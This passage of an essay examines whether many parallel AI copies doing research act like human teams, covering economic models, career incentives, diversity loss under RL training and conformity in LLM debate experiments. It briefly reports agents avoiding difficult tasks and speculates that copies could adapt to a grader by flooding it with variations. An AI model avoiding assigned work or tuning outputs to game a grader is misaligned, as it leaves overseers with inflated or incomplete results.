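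In a further experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model's reasoning also began to include self-questioning and disagreement, though neither was rewarded, but attempts to reconcile the conflicting approaches hardly increased. They also prepared two versions of another small model for this training, one with solutions written as dialogues and the other with solutions to the same problems written as monologues. Partway through training, the first solved 40% of the puzzles and the second about 18%.

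These results support the claim that copies need not think alike, since even a single copy can produce several competing approaches. They also fit Evans and colleagues' view that disagreement is useful. However, all the voices shared one context and worked on problems with known answers. Separate copies could also disagree about which problem is worth solving.

If groups of agents are societies, consensus pressure and hierarchy are likely to affect them as they affect human teams. An operator could then apply what social scientists have learned about those teams, for example by letting copies work alone before they compare results.

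### How economists count parallel researchers

Economists who model technological progress usually reduce all the members of a research group to one quantity. The simplest version is

effective research input = N<sup>λ</sup>

where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers provide a hundred times the input. If λ is 0.5, they provide ten times the input, because the square root of 100 is 10, and a hundredfold increase in input takes 10,000 times as many researchers. At 0.8, a hundred times as many researchers provide about 40 times the input.

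Economists call λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. It is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If two laboratories prove the same theorem in the same month, they use twice the effort to produce one theorem. Researchers of any ability can duplicate work, so making every copy cleverer does not by itself raise λ.

Even a small difference in λ could matter a great deal if AI systems take over AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when progress in AI software could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. He writes the speed of progress as

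Ȧ = δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. One way for progress to feed on itself is through efficiency, because better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. If η (eta) measures how strongly efficiency responds to better technology, the return on this route is

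r = λη/β

The parameter r is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 from recent AI progress, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. People did most of the research behind these figures. Because λ multiplies the whole expression, r would fall just below 1 if λ were 7% lower for copies than for those people and everything else stayed the same, which would be enough to change the forecast. The historical data yield only combinations of λ with the other numbers, and Tadepalli does not estimate λ separately, so there is no value to check.

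Tadepalli also objects to treating all researchers as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model adds a second condition, that AI must become able to do new kinds of research task quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, and extra copies make little difference. Progress meets both conditions and keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

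### A ceiling on parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) disputes an implication of any λ above 0, that an operator can get as much research input as desired by adding enough copies. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers to the team will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, put it in place and test it, and doubling productivity will probably take several rounds of this.

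Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the production line would be one example, since engineers could test many changes on it at once. The software that runs a team of AI agents is another. At any moment, the scarcer of two things limits research:

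effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, capacity for parallel work)

If today's tools can support at most a thousand copies working on a problem, the next thousand add nothing until the tools improve, and improving the tools is itself a research problem with its own limits. Trammell thinks that in the past tools have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers held back progress more than the tools did. If AI systems could do all the research, their number might grow so fast that the tools became the tighter limit.

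He expects the outcome to depend on how quickly the capacity for parallel work rises. To illustrate his three cases, suppose that each time AI technology becomes twice as good, the available chips can do the work of four times as many researchers.

- If the capacity for parallel work also grows at least fourfold, the ceiling never gets in the way, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
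- If the capacity grows threefold, faster than the technology but slower than the number of researchers, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If the capacity only doubles, in step with the technology, progress may be faster than before but settles at a steady rate of growth.

Trammell sees two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. For example, a researcher can't choose the next training run until the last has finished. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Second, the copies need to make plans that don't duplicate each other, learn from one another's results, and agree on who does what.

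Trammell accepts part of the case for a company of copies, since copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. He therefore expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together when AI replaces people. He adds that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave to start a competing company. But he thinks there is still a ceiling on how many can usefully work together, so a population of copies that keeps growing may eventually reach it.

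Nobody knows how high the ceiling is, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would need careful design, because progress also slows when a group of any size has used up the easy improvements.

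### Ten copies of Ava

Participants in an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* tested these ideas on an imaginary person. The paper, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should take seriously the possibility of runaway growth in AI capabilities. A critic objected that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two researchers, because the second is an identical clone of the first.

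A defender of the paper replied with the case of Ava, a talented machine learning researcher at a leading laboratory. The defender imagined a machine that could duplicate her, and compared ten copies of Ava with ten new employees. The copies would start with no ideas or experience beyond Ava's, but they could acquire more, as engineers often do when they move to a new subject. The laboratory would hire the employees from a limited pool of talent, so the more it hired, the weaker the later ones would be compared with Ava. The defender concluded that research effort should grow almost in proportion to the number of copies, but agreed that this was not true by definition.

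The critic accepted that the first few copies of Ava would add about as much as the original, but said a large company made up entirely of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all her blind spots built in. The critic argued that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people, and that five copies of a chatbot would not produce ideas five times as good as one copy's.

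Part of the disagreement is over what to compare the copies with. Suppose that the first new employee is as good as Ava, each later one does 10% less than the one before, and none of them duplicates another's work. Ten employees then do the work of about 6.5 Avas, and ten copies of Ava match them if λ is about 0.81. A hundred employees do the work of only ten Avas, because the last ones add almost nothing, so a hundred copies match them even if λ is 0.5. In this invented example, copying compares better with hiring when the numbers are large, as the defender expected, but the example measures only the amount of research. The critic also worried that everyone at the company would miss the same idea, and adding more copies of Ava would not fix that.

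Trammell agrees with the critic about today's AI models, which he describes as much less varied than a human team of the same size. A hundred Einsteins, he writes, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks future groups of AI systems could be more varied than human teams, since developers can alter a model far more than anyone can alter a person.

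### Where the views part

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements, at least for particular models and ways of organising them.

- Do copies choose safer projects when something depends on the result? Dwarkesh and Trammell both expect copies to work for the company that runs them, with no rival interests. An operator could test this by changing what happens to a copy after a failed project, such as whether it gets more computing time, and seeing whether it then picks different projects.
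- Do copies go on disagreeing after they see each other's conclusions? Kim and colleagues found lively disagreement inside one model, and the critic of the cloned Avas expects groupthink. An experimenter could give one copy good evidence against what the rest believe and see whether it changes their minds or gives in.
- How fast does the cost of working together rise as the group grows? Dwarkesh expects it to stay low, while Trammell thinks it could limit the number of useful copies. The time, computation and errors that go into exchanging and combining results would show who is closer.
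- Does a central planner find more new directions than a group without one? Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory favours central direction in general but makes a possible exception for innovation, and Evans's work on human teams favours flat ones. The same copies could work on the same problem under both arrangements.
- How much of one copy's know-how can another copy use? If nothing is lost, as Dwarkesh expects, a copy that receives a colleague's notes should do as well as the colleague who wrote them.
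- Can different roles or starting points make up for identical weights? Evans and colleagues think that roles matter more than who fills them. A group of copies with assigned roles should then propose about as many distinct ideas as an equally large group of different models.
- At what number do extra copies stop helping, and do better tools raise it? A low limit that stayed put would support Trammell's slower forecasts, and a limit that rose as fast as the number of copies would support Dwarkesh.

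## Do copies have anything that plays the part of careers and credit?

Scientists need publications to get jobs, grants and promotions, and a failed project rarely produces any. A scientist who hopes to make a great discovery may still choose a safe project to keep the laboratory open. A research copy has no job to lose, but training, in which developers reward some outputs over others, could influence its choices as a career would. So could operators' decisions about which projects get more computing time.

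### Why hidden effort makes scientists cautious

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, modelled why the scientific community doesn't simply reward risk, given that it sets its own rewards. They argue that the community sees results but not the work behind them. A hiring committee that finds an empty year on a CV can't tell whether the scientist tried something very hard or did very little.

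Each scientist in the model chooses a level of risk, r, and a level of effort, e, both between 0 and 1. Risk is the probability that the project yields nothing publishable even with full effort. The result has a value v, which is zero if the scientist can't publish it. Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Effort makes success more likely, but scientists find it costly. The community decides what reward w(v) to give for a result of each value, and the scientist's payoff is

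average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

Here u is how much a reward is worth to the scientist and c is how much the scientist dislikes the effort. Each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before, as a second salary is worth less than the first. The scientists therefore dislike risking their livelihoods, though they do not object to scientific risk in itself.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a scientist publishes with probability e(1 − r) and published results have an average value of r, so average output is

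s = e × r × (1 − r)

In the model, u(w) = √w, c(e) = 0.1e², and society is assumed to give the community rewards equal to the value of what it produces. Output is highest, at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of one half.

If the community could see effort, it would give 0.25 to everyone who worked hard on a project with the right level of risk, whether or not the project succeeded. Each scientist's payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. When effort is hidden, this fixed reward gives scientists no reason to work, because someone who did nothing would get √0.25 = 0.5. The community therefore has to reward a publication more than a failure. The extra reward makes people work, but it also penalises anyone whose risky project fails.

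Larger rewards for great discoveries help only partly. With the numbers above, if the reward equals the value of the result, a scientist does best with a risk of one third, and output falls to 0.22. Steeper rewards could bring risk back to one half, but they would leave many scientists with very little. The scientists in the model prefer a more equal system, under which output is about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the maximum.

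The model explains why scientists in general are cautious, but not why large teams would be more cautious than small ones. Gross and Bergstrom apply it to individuals and small teams, and exclude huge projects like those in high-energy physics, where everyone can see who is working. In their model, risk-taking stays at its most productive level whenever effort is visible, even if nobody can observe the risk. Scientists on the largest human teams should therefore have less career reason to be cautious.

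Seeing how the work was done should also weaken this effect among copies. An operator can log every command a copy ran and every result it received, and so can tell a failure after forty well-designed experiments from a failure after two careless ones. But this helps only if the operator reads the logs. If the system records only a final score, copies are in the same position as scientists with a bare CV.

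### Dividing credit among co-authors

Career caution could still grow with team size if shared credit makes risky projects less attractive to join. Suppose a safe project yields 1 unit of credit with probability 0.9, for an average of 0.9, and a risky one yields 40 units with probability 0.05, for an average of 2. If co-authors split credit equally, two people on the risky project average 1 unit each, which is more than the 0.9 each would average alone on a safe project. Three people average only 0.67 each, so each would do better alone on a safe project.

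By the same reasoning, a team of ten needs a project that yields more than 9 on average. A dependable project with a 90% chance of success has to yield more than 10 if it succeeds, while one with a 5% chance has to yield more than 180, and few projects are that valuable. But this result depends on how a field awards credit. If every co-author can claim the whole paper, each averages 2 on the risky project no matter how many others join.

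Members of a team also differ in how much failure their careers can survive. A professor with several projects can recover if one fails, but a doctoral student with a single project may not. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, point out that researchers at different career stages need different amounts of success to stand out, and so may disagree about how much risk to take. Such career worries could affect large teams more. In an invented example where each prospective member has an 80% chance of accepting a given risk, two people both accept it 64% of the time, but ten all accept it only 11% of the time.

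Copies of a model don't divide credit unless an operator sets up some form of credit for them. A copy doesn't give up a better project when it joins a team, and copies don't differ in career stage.

### When competition encourages risk

Careers can also push people to take risks. Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model a contest in which N researchers compete for K equal prizes, such as faculty jobs, and the most valuable successful results win. Suppose there are prizes for a quarter of a large field and everyone picks projects with a 50% chance of success. Twice as many people then succeed as there are prizes. Anyone who picks a slightly riskier project will win a prize if it succeeds, because the result will be more valuable than all the others. Everyone has this incentive to take more risk until projects have about a 25% chance of success, which matches the share of researchers who can win a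 prize.

Scientists' behaviour shows both pressures. According to *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedicine and chemistry, scientists pass up most opportunities for risky work but still take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations. Prize winners use rare, risky strategies more often than other scientists.

An operator can give copies an incentive to gamble or to play safe. If only the copy with the best result out of twenty gets more computing time, each has reason to gamble. A safe project makes more sense if every copy whose last project failed has to stop. Copies may not respond to these rules as scientists do, because a model has no obvious reason to care whether a particular instance keeps running. Rewards in training are more likely to affect their behavior, since they change the weights directly.

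### Leaving the risk to others

Scientists who share their results have another reason to avoid risk: someone else may take it for them. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated science as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns the odds of a slot machine only by playing it. Testing an unpopular theory is like playing a machine that currently looks worse. The tester gives up a turn on the better-looking machine, but everyone learns from the result. Each scientist would rather let others do it, so the community tests too few unpopular ideas. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging risky, unpopular research would sometimes produce better outcomes than leaving scientists alone.

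The problem can get worse as a group grows. Suppose a risky test takes 1 unit of effort from whoever runs it and gives every member information worth 0.3. In a group of two, the information is worth 0.6 in total, so the test isn't worth running. In a group of ten, it is worth 3 in total, but whoever runs the test still gets only 0.3, so each member leaves it to someone else and the group misses a test worth three times the effort.

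Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, gave people a task of this kind and found behaviour consistent with free-riding. They also found some "lonely pioneers", who kept exploring when others did not. In related simulations, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that Zollman and Kummerfeld's earlier findings about the benefits of less communication between scientists hold only for some parameter values. This shows how much the results of such simulations can depend on their settings, though it does not refute the free-rider argument.

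Copies that post every result to a common forum can free-ride on each other's experiments. Whether they have a motive to do so depends on how their developer scores them. A copy that has learned to maximise its own score does best by waiting for another copy to test a strange idea, while one that has learned to maximise the group's best result has no reason to wait. This is an inference from models of human behaviour, but it is one of the clearer ways a career-like incentive could make a large group of copies more cautious than a small one.

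### Funders who tolerate failure

If fear of failure makes scientists cautious, they should take more risks when a funder promises not to punish failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives its investigators long-term, open-ended support and tolerates early failure, while scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and more specific plans to fulfil. The HHMI investigators did better. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher has to believe "that short-term failure will not be punished".

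The size of the advantage is open to doubt. Nintil, a blog about science and its funding, calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that HHMI supports a narrow elite. If an institute is good at picking scientists, its funding terms will seem to have made them better, and statistical matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure.

A larger study, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), analysed 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 to see whether riskier projects were less likely to be renewed. After controlling for the investigator, the institution and the type of grant, the renewal rate was 11.1 percentage points lower for the most disruptive tenth of grants than for the least disruptive tenth, a relative drop of 24%. Grants that took an investigator away from earlier work, or that produced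 either great successes or failures, also had lower renewal rates. The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators. Because the study was observational, something else about these grants may explain part of the gap.

Accountability to a funder also seems to matter apart from team size, since small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones in the 2019 study. In the 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues compared government-funded papers with unfunded papers from the same journals and years, 4.9 million in all, and found that small funded teams were substantially less disruptive than unfunded ones. But the grants may not have caused the difference, because funders may have chosen teams that already had cautious plans.

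### Twenty projects under one budget

Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a funder with many independent projects can absorb risk better than any one scientist. The safe and risky projects from the co-author example show how much better.

A lone researcher who takes the risky project ends up with nothing 95% of the time. Under Gross and Bergstrom's rule that a reward w is worth √w to the researcher, the risky project is worth 0.05 × √40 ≈ 0.32 and the safe one 0.9. The researcher therefore takes the safe project, even though the risky one produces more than twice as much on average.

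Now suppose twenty researchers each take a different risky project and share the proceeds equally. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

The arrangement is worth about 1.10 to each of them, compared with 0.95 if they pool twenty safe projects. So they now prefer the risky projects, even though they dislike gambling as much as before.

People seldom pool credit this completely, and a likely reason is that effort is hard to observe. Someone who gets a twentieth of whatever the group earns has little to gain from working late. A laboratory that runs twenty copies may avoid this problem, because it collects all the proceeds and can check the logs for effort. In principle, a large group of copies under one budget could therefore take more risk per project than a small human team.

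This holds only if the projects are independent. If all twenty copies choose the same risky project, and it either works for all of them or for none, the chance of success is 5%, the same as for one copy. If the twenty copies work on five distinct projects, the chance is 23%. Copies with the same weights may well favour the same project, so an operator who wants the 64% chance may have to assign them different projects.

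### Selection can do the work of ambition

Selection could produce cautious scientists even if they never think about their careers. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated 100 laboratories that gain credit from successful projects. Old laboratories close, and former students of the most successful laboratories open new ones with similar habits. Conservative laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit per success. Risky laboratories earn more per success but succeed less often, and their success rates vary.

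Selection in this model can favour risk because, although most risky laboratories do badly, a few do so well that their students take over much of the field. The advantage disappears if students can't repeat their supervisor's success. With one of O'Connor's settings and a payoff of 5, the best risky laboratory succeeds 38% of the time and averages 1.9 units of credit per project, more than twice the conservative average of 0.8. If its students have to draw a new success rate at random, they average only about 0.58, and conservative laboratories, which do pass on their success, gradually replace them.

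Training a model resembles this process in one respect, which is that outputs that earn a high reward become more likely and habits that earn rewards repeatedly become stronger. Checking the code twice is easy to repeat, while the insight behind an unusual experiment may work only once. Training could therefore strengthen cautious habits without giving the model anything like a fear of failure. O'Connor's model concerns human laboratories, so the parallel is only suggestive.

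### What training rewards do to research ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) gives direct evidence on one kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In its experiment, the model being trained proposed research ideas, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. On one task, the reward was the accuracy of a language model after further training. On the other, the ideas were for training a small language model from scratch, and a lower prediction error earned a higher reward.

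During training, the average reward rose, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The model also converged on two simple ideas: replacing one standard method of rescaling the numbers inside a network with another, and keeping a running average. The experimenters had wanted "one breakthrough idea" more than many safe ones with a high average.

The scoring rule probably contributed. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, an idea whose code failed to run earned a reward of 0. Suppose the existing method reaches 50% accuracy. A trivial change that leaves accuracy unchanged earns 0.5 every time. An ambitious idea that would raise accuracy to 70% has to run successfully about 71% of the time to earn as much on average. A real laboratory whose experiment crashes loses that experiment but keeps its old method, while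 under this rule a crash scores the same as having no method at all. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so no idea on this task could earn forty times the reward of a safe one.

A crash can come from careless code or a difficult idea, and a score of 0 doesn't distinguish them. This problem is similar to the one in Gross and Bergstrom's 2024 model. In the experiment, the ideas the model had reasoned about longest were also less likely to run.

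Researchers can draw different lessons from this result. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses a similar case to test whether AI models choose the same next step as the original researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective so that training would improve the best ideas as well as the average. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, made the same choice as the original researchers, which was to improve the system that writes the code so that complex ideas could succeed. If the original researchers are right, the preference for simple ideas comes more from unreliable coding than from the reward, and it may fade as coding improves.

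The experiment tested one fairly small model on two machine learning tasks, so it does not establish that the strongest current models prefer incremental projects when they choose freely. Agents may also be cautious for reasons that have little to do with training rewards. For example, the software company Cursor found that its agents avoided difficult tasks when none of them was in charge.

### One copy gains and many copies lose

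Evidence from mathematics and coding shows why this kind of training might matter more for a large group. Researchers often measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliable a single attempt is, and pass@64 shows what share of the problems 64 separate attempts solve between them.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. One copy that tries each problem once solves one on average, and 64 copies that do the same solve nearly all ten between them. If training makes the model certain to solve three of the problems and unable to solve the rest, the number solved rises from one to three for a single copy but falls from nearly ten to three for 64 copies.

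Milder versions of this pattern occur in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a case in which reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model, by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall may amount to a single problem, since the two figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also describes this training as often raising scores on one attempt while lowering scores on many.

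*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason. When a reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that can find ten different ones, so the reward does nothing to preserve the other nine. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can preserve some variety.

The loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* attributes it partly to continued training on problems that the model already solves. When the experimenters trained only on problems the model had never solved in its observed attempts, its success within 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several remedies, including rewarding success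 in any of k attempts instead of scoring each attempt separately. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes another, which stores varied correct solutions from the original model for use in training and achieved a good balance between accuracy and variety on six mathematics tests.

These experiments measured solutions to problems with known answers. If the same thing happens when models choose research projects, a laboratory could pick the model with the best average score and end up with a worse group of researchers. The loss would appear only when many copies worked at once.

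### Graders, deadlines and the computing budget

After training, copies may still depend on an automatic grader to decide which of their ideas count as good. Human graders can be hard on unusual ideas. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. But Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novel NIH grants were renewed more often, so reviewers may object to only some kinds of novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* adds that automation lets researchers adapt faster to what reviewers reward. A human scientist might take several years to learn a committee's tastes, while a group of copies could submit thousands of variations to a grader in a day. This argument is about what could happen and does not rest on measurements of copies.

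A grader also has to decide how long to wait before scoring an idea. Disruptive papers can take decades to become very highly cited, while Anthropic's nine copies of Claude received a score for their ideas within days. A quick score is useful when the goal is to close a known gap, but it captures the early failures of disruptive research and misses the later successes. Quick scoring would affect one copy as much as a hundred, so it would make all their research more developmental without creating a difference between small and large groups.

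The computing budget is different, because running a copy takes much less computing than many of the experiments the copies propose. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing for twenty experiments, each with an independent 5% chance of a major success. Its chance of at least one success is 64%. If each experiment needs ten times as much computing, the laboratory can run only two, and the chance falls to about 10%. A thousand extra copies would not raise either figure unless they found better experiments or ones that needed less computing.

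A larger group of copies would propose more experiments for the same few slots. A scientist whose proposal fails at one agency can try another, but a copy inside a company has only one funder. If that company allocates computing time to projects with a record of steady gains, more copies will compete harder to look dependable, much as scientists do when they seek grant renewals. If it reserves part of the budget for ideas that will probably fail, and doesn't count those failures against the copies that proposed them, a larger group can give the company more such ideas to choose from.

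## Do copies yield to consensus?

A copy may drop an unusual idea and adopt the other copies' view if it reads their messages before its next step and finds that they all reached a different conclusion. This can happen even when nothing depends on whether the idea succeeds. Experimenters can measure the effect by comparing copies' answers before and after they see one another's.

### How large human groups settle on common ground

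James Evans's view that large teams fall back on "yesterday's hits" comes partly from his own experience. He told The Conversation that big federations of scientists stifle some kinds of ideas and make people less likely to follow unusual paths. His example was the detection of gravitational waves, reported in a paper with more than 1,000 authors. Evans called it possibly the most conservative experiment in history, because it tested a hypothesis Albert Einstein had proposed a century earlier. But the project needed many people whatever they agreed on, so it is weak evidence about consensus.

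In a 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues cite better evidence, from experiments and observations of groups. Under certain conditions, people in large groups came up with fewer ideas, recalled less of what they had learned, rejected outside views more often and tended to neutralise one another's opinions.

The preprint's data are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues used the journals in each paper's reference list to score how unusual its mix of sources was. The mix became more unusual as teams grew to about eight members and then more conventional, until teams of 20 scored a third as high as single authors. A team of 20 has presumably read more than a team of eight, so it is unlikely to be short of material. Larger teams seem to drop unusual combinations somewhere between reading and publishing, and the need to agree is one possible reason.

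Scientists can also converge without discussion. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 250,000 physics abstracts and identified 303 "superstar" authors from their citation records. Papers by researchers who cited a superstar most often were about 8% more alike than papers by those who cited the same superstar least. The superstars may not have caused this, since people who work on the same subject tend to cite the same authors. Copies that check a leaderboard before each attempt are in a similar position, because they can all see whose method is ahead.

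Some human reasons for giving in, such as fear of ridicule, have no obvious counterpart in a copy. But a copy's next step depends on the text in its context, so nine colleagues' conclusions in that text are likely to affect what it writes.

### Counting the independent members of a team

If ten people copy one person's answer, a vote among all eleven is worth no more than that person's opinion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply a correction that survey statisticians use for this problem. It gives the effective team size, the number of fully independent members who would supply as much evidence as the actual team:

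N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the actual number of members and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two members' errors. If ρ is 0, one member's errors don't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all members are right or wrong together. A team of 30 has an effective size of 30 when ρ is 0, about 7.7 when ρ is 0.1, and about 1.9 when ρ is 0.5.

The effective team size is the number of independent members whose result would have the same variance as the actual team's. If each member is right with probability p, the share of N independent members who are right has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. A correlation of ρ between each pair of members multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the effective team size is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

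To predict what happens as a team grows, one also has to know whether ρ changes with N. Bertalanič and Fortuna propose the law

ρ = cN<sup>−β</sup>

where c sets the level of correlation and β (beta) how quickly it falls as members join. The value of β determines which of three patterns a team follows. The examples here use c = 0.5.

- **β = 0, a hard ceiling.** Correlation stays the same at every size, and the effective team size can't exceed 1/c. A hundred members count as 1.98 and ten thousand as 2.
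- **β between 0 and 1, sublinear growth.** Extra members keep helping, but by less and less. With β = 0.5, a hundred members count as about 17 and ten thousand as about 196.
- **β of 1 or more, linear growth.** Effective size grows in proportion to actual size. With β = 1, a hundred members count as 67 and ten thousand as about 6,700.

The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed that each person contributed less as the team grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the name because the curves have a similar shape, and do not claim that AI agents slack off as people do.

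### How agreement spreads in a discussion

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the correlation with a simple model of conformity. In each round, every agent sees the answers of k others. An agent that disagrees with the most common answer has a probability α (alpha) of switching for each peer it sees holding that answer, while agents that already hold it stay put. After τ (tau) rounds, agreement is approximately

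ρ<sub>after</sub> = 1 − (1 − ρ<sub>before</sub>)(1 − α)<sup>kτ</sup>

Only the product of k and τ matters, so seeing four peers for three rounds has the same effect as seeing two peers for six. If agreement starts at 0.8 and α is 5%, either arrangement raises it to about 0.89. The formula is an approximation for teams that already mostly agree.

In the model, even if each copy sees only a few others, agreement settles at a level that doesn't depend on group size, which is the condition for a hard ceiling. A group could avoid this ceiling only if both the copies' initial similarity and their tendency to switch shrank towards zero as the group grew.

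The model did better on arithmetic problems than on multiple-choice questions. In teams of ten answering arithmetic problems, agreement rose from about 0.5 when the number of peers times the number of rounds was 2 to about 0.67 when it was 12, and different combinations of peers and rounds that multiplied to 12 gave nearly equal results. On multiple-choice questions, agreement was already high at a product of 2 and didn't rise with more exchange.

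### What thirty debating copies produced

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion weights, in teams of one to 30 copies. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer in two more rounds. The team's answer was the one most copies gave at the end.

In the debate condition, each copy saw the others' answers and brief reasons. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own earlier answer, presented as if a teammate had written it. In the noise condition, it saw answers of about the same length, but to different questions. Comparing the three conditions separates the effect of other copies' opinions from the effect of having another try.

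The copies answered 724 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 198 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also worked through 1,017 arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard, which have no list of options. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated effective team size as 2<sup>H</sup>, where H is the entropy of the team's answers, the same measure that Chen and colleagues used to count families of methods. The figures for teams of 30 were:

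| Test | Debate | Self-correction | Noise | Debate among three model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 2.25 |

Debate capped the number of effective members on all three tests, at about 1.2 for the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 for the arithmetic. Consensus had its clearest effect on the arithmetic, where 30 copies that worked separately gave as much variety as six independent members, while 30 that debated gave less than two would. The share of pairs of copies with the same answer rose from 51% before the debate to 78% after it. On MMLU-Hard, 97% of pairs already agreed before the debate, so there was almost no variety for it to remove.

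Debate also made it more likely that all 30 copies would give the same wrong answer, which no voting rule can correct. This happened on 26% of the arithmetic problems after debate, compared with 3% after self-correction.

Despite all this, the teams were about equally accurate with and without debate. On GSM-Hard, teams got 26.4% of answers right after debate and 28.2% after self-correction, up from 10% for a single copy. Most of the improvement seems to have come from trying again, which a copy can do without colleagues.

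Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, showed the same pattern. Mixing all three families in one team raised the fitted ceilings, for example from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard. The mixed teams still had a ceiling, because β stayed at zero in the results, although Bertalanič and Fortuna's abstract describes the change as an escape from the hard ceiling. Mixed teams were also not always more accurate. On samples of 200 questions, they got 32% right on GSM-Hard, more than the Qwen teams, but only 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, where the Qwen teams had scored 57.9% on the full set.

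Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to teams of two, three and five, and it predicted the effective size of larger teams with an average error of 5–12%, depending on the model. A laboratory could therefore use a small trial to estimate the effective size of a team of 30 copies before paying for it, at least on questions like these.

### Does the pull grow with the number of copies?

Consensus pressure would make small teams of copies more disruptive than large ones only if it got stronger with team size. The best evidence is the share of copies that started with a minority answer and ended with the most common first answer. On GSM-Hard, this share was 25% in teams of five, 34% in teams of ten and 41% in teams of 30. With self-correction, where copies didn't see each other's answers, it was 2–3% at every size, so nearly all the switching came from seeing other copies' answers. The share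 also rose on MMLU-Hard, from 38% to 62%, but showed no steady trend on GPQA.

The pull grew much more slowly than the number of peers. On GSM-Hard, a copy in a team of 30 saw about seven times as many peers as a copy in a team of five, but was less than twice as likely to switch. This contradicts the model's assumption that each peer has the same effect. A later study of more capable models, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that ten peers often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less.

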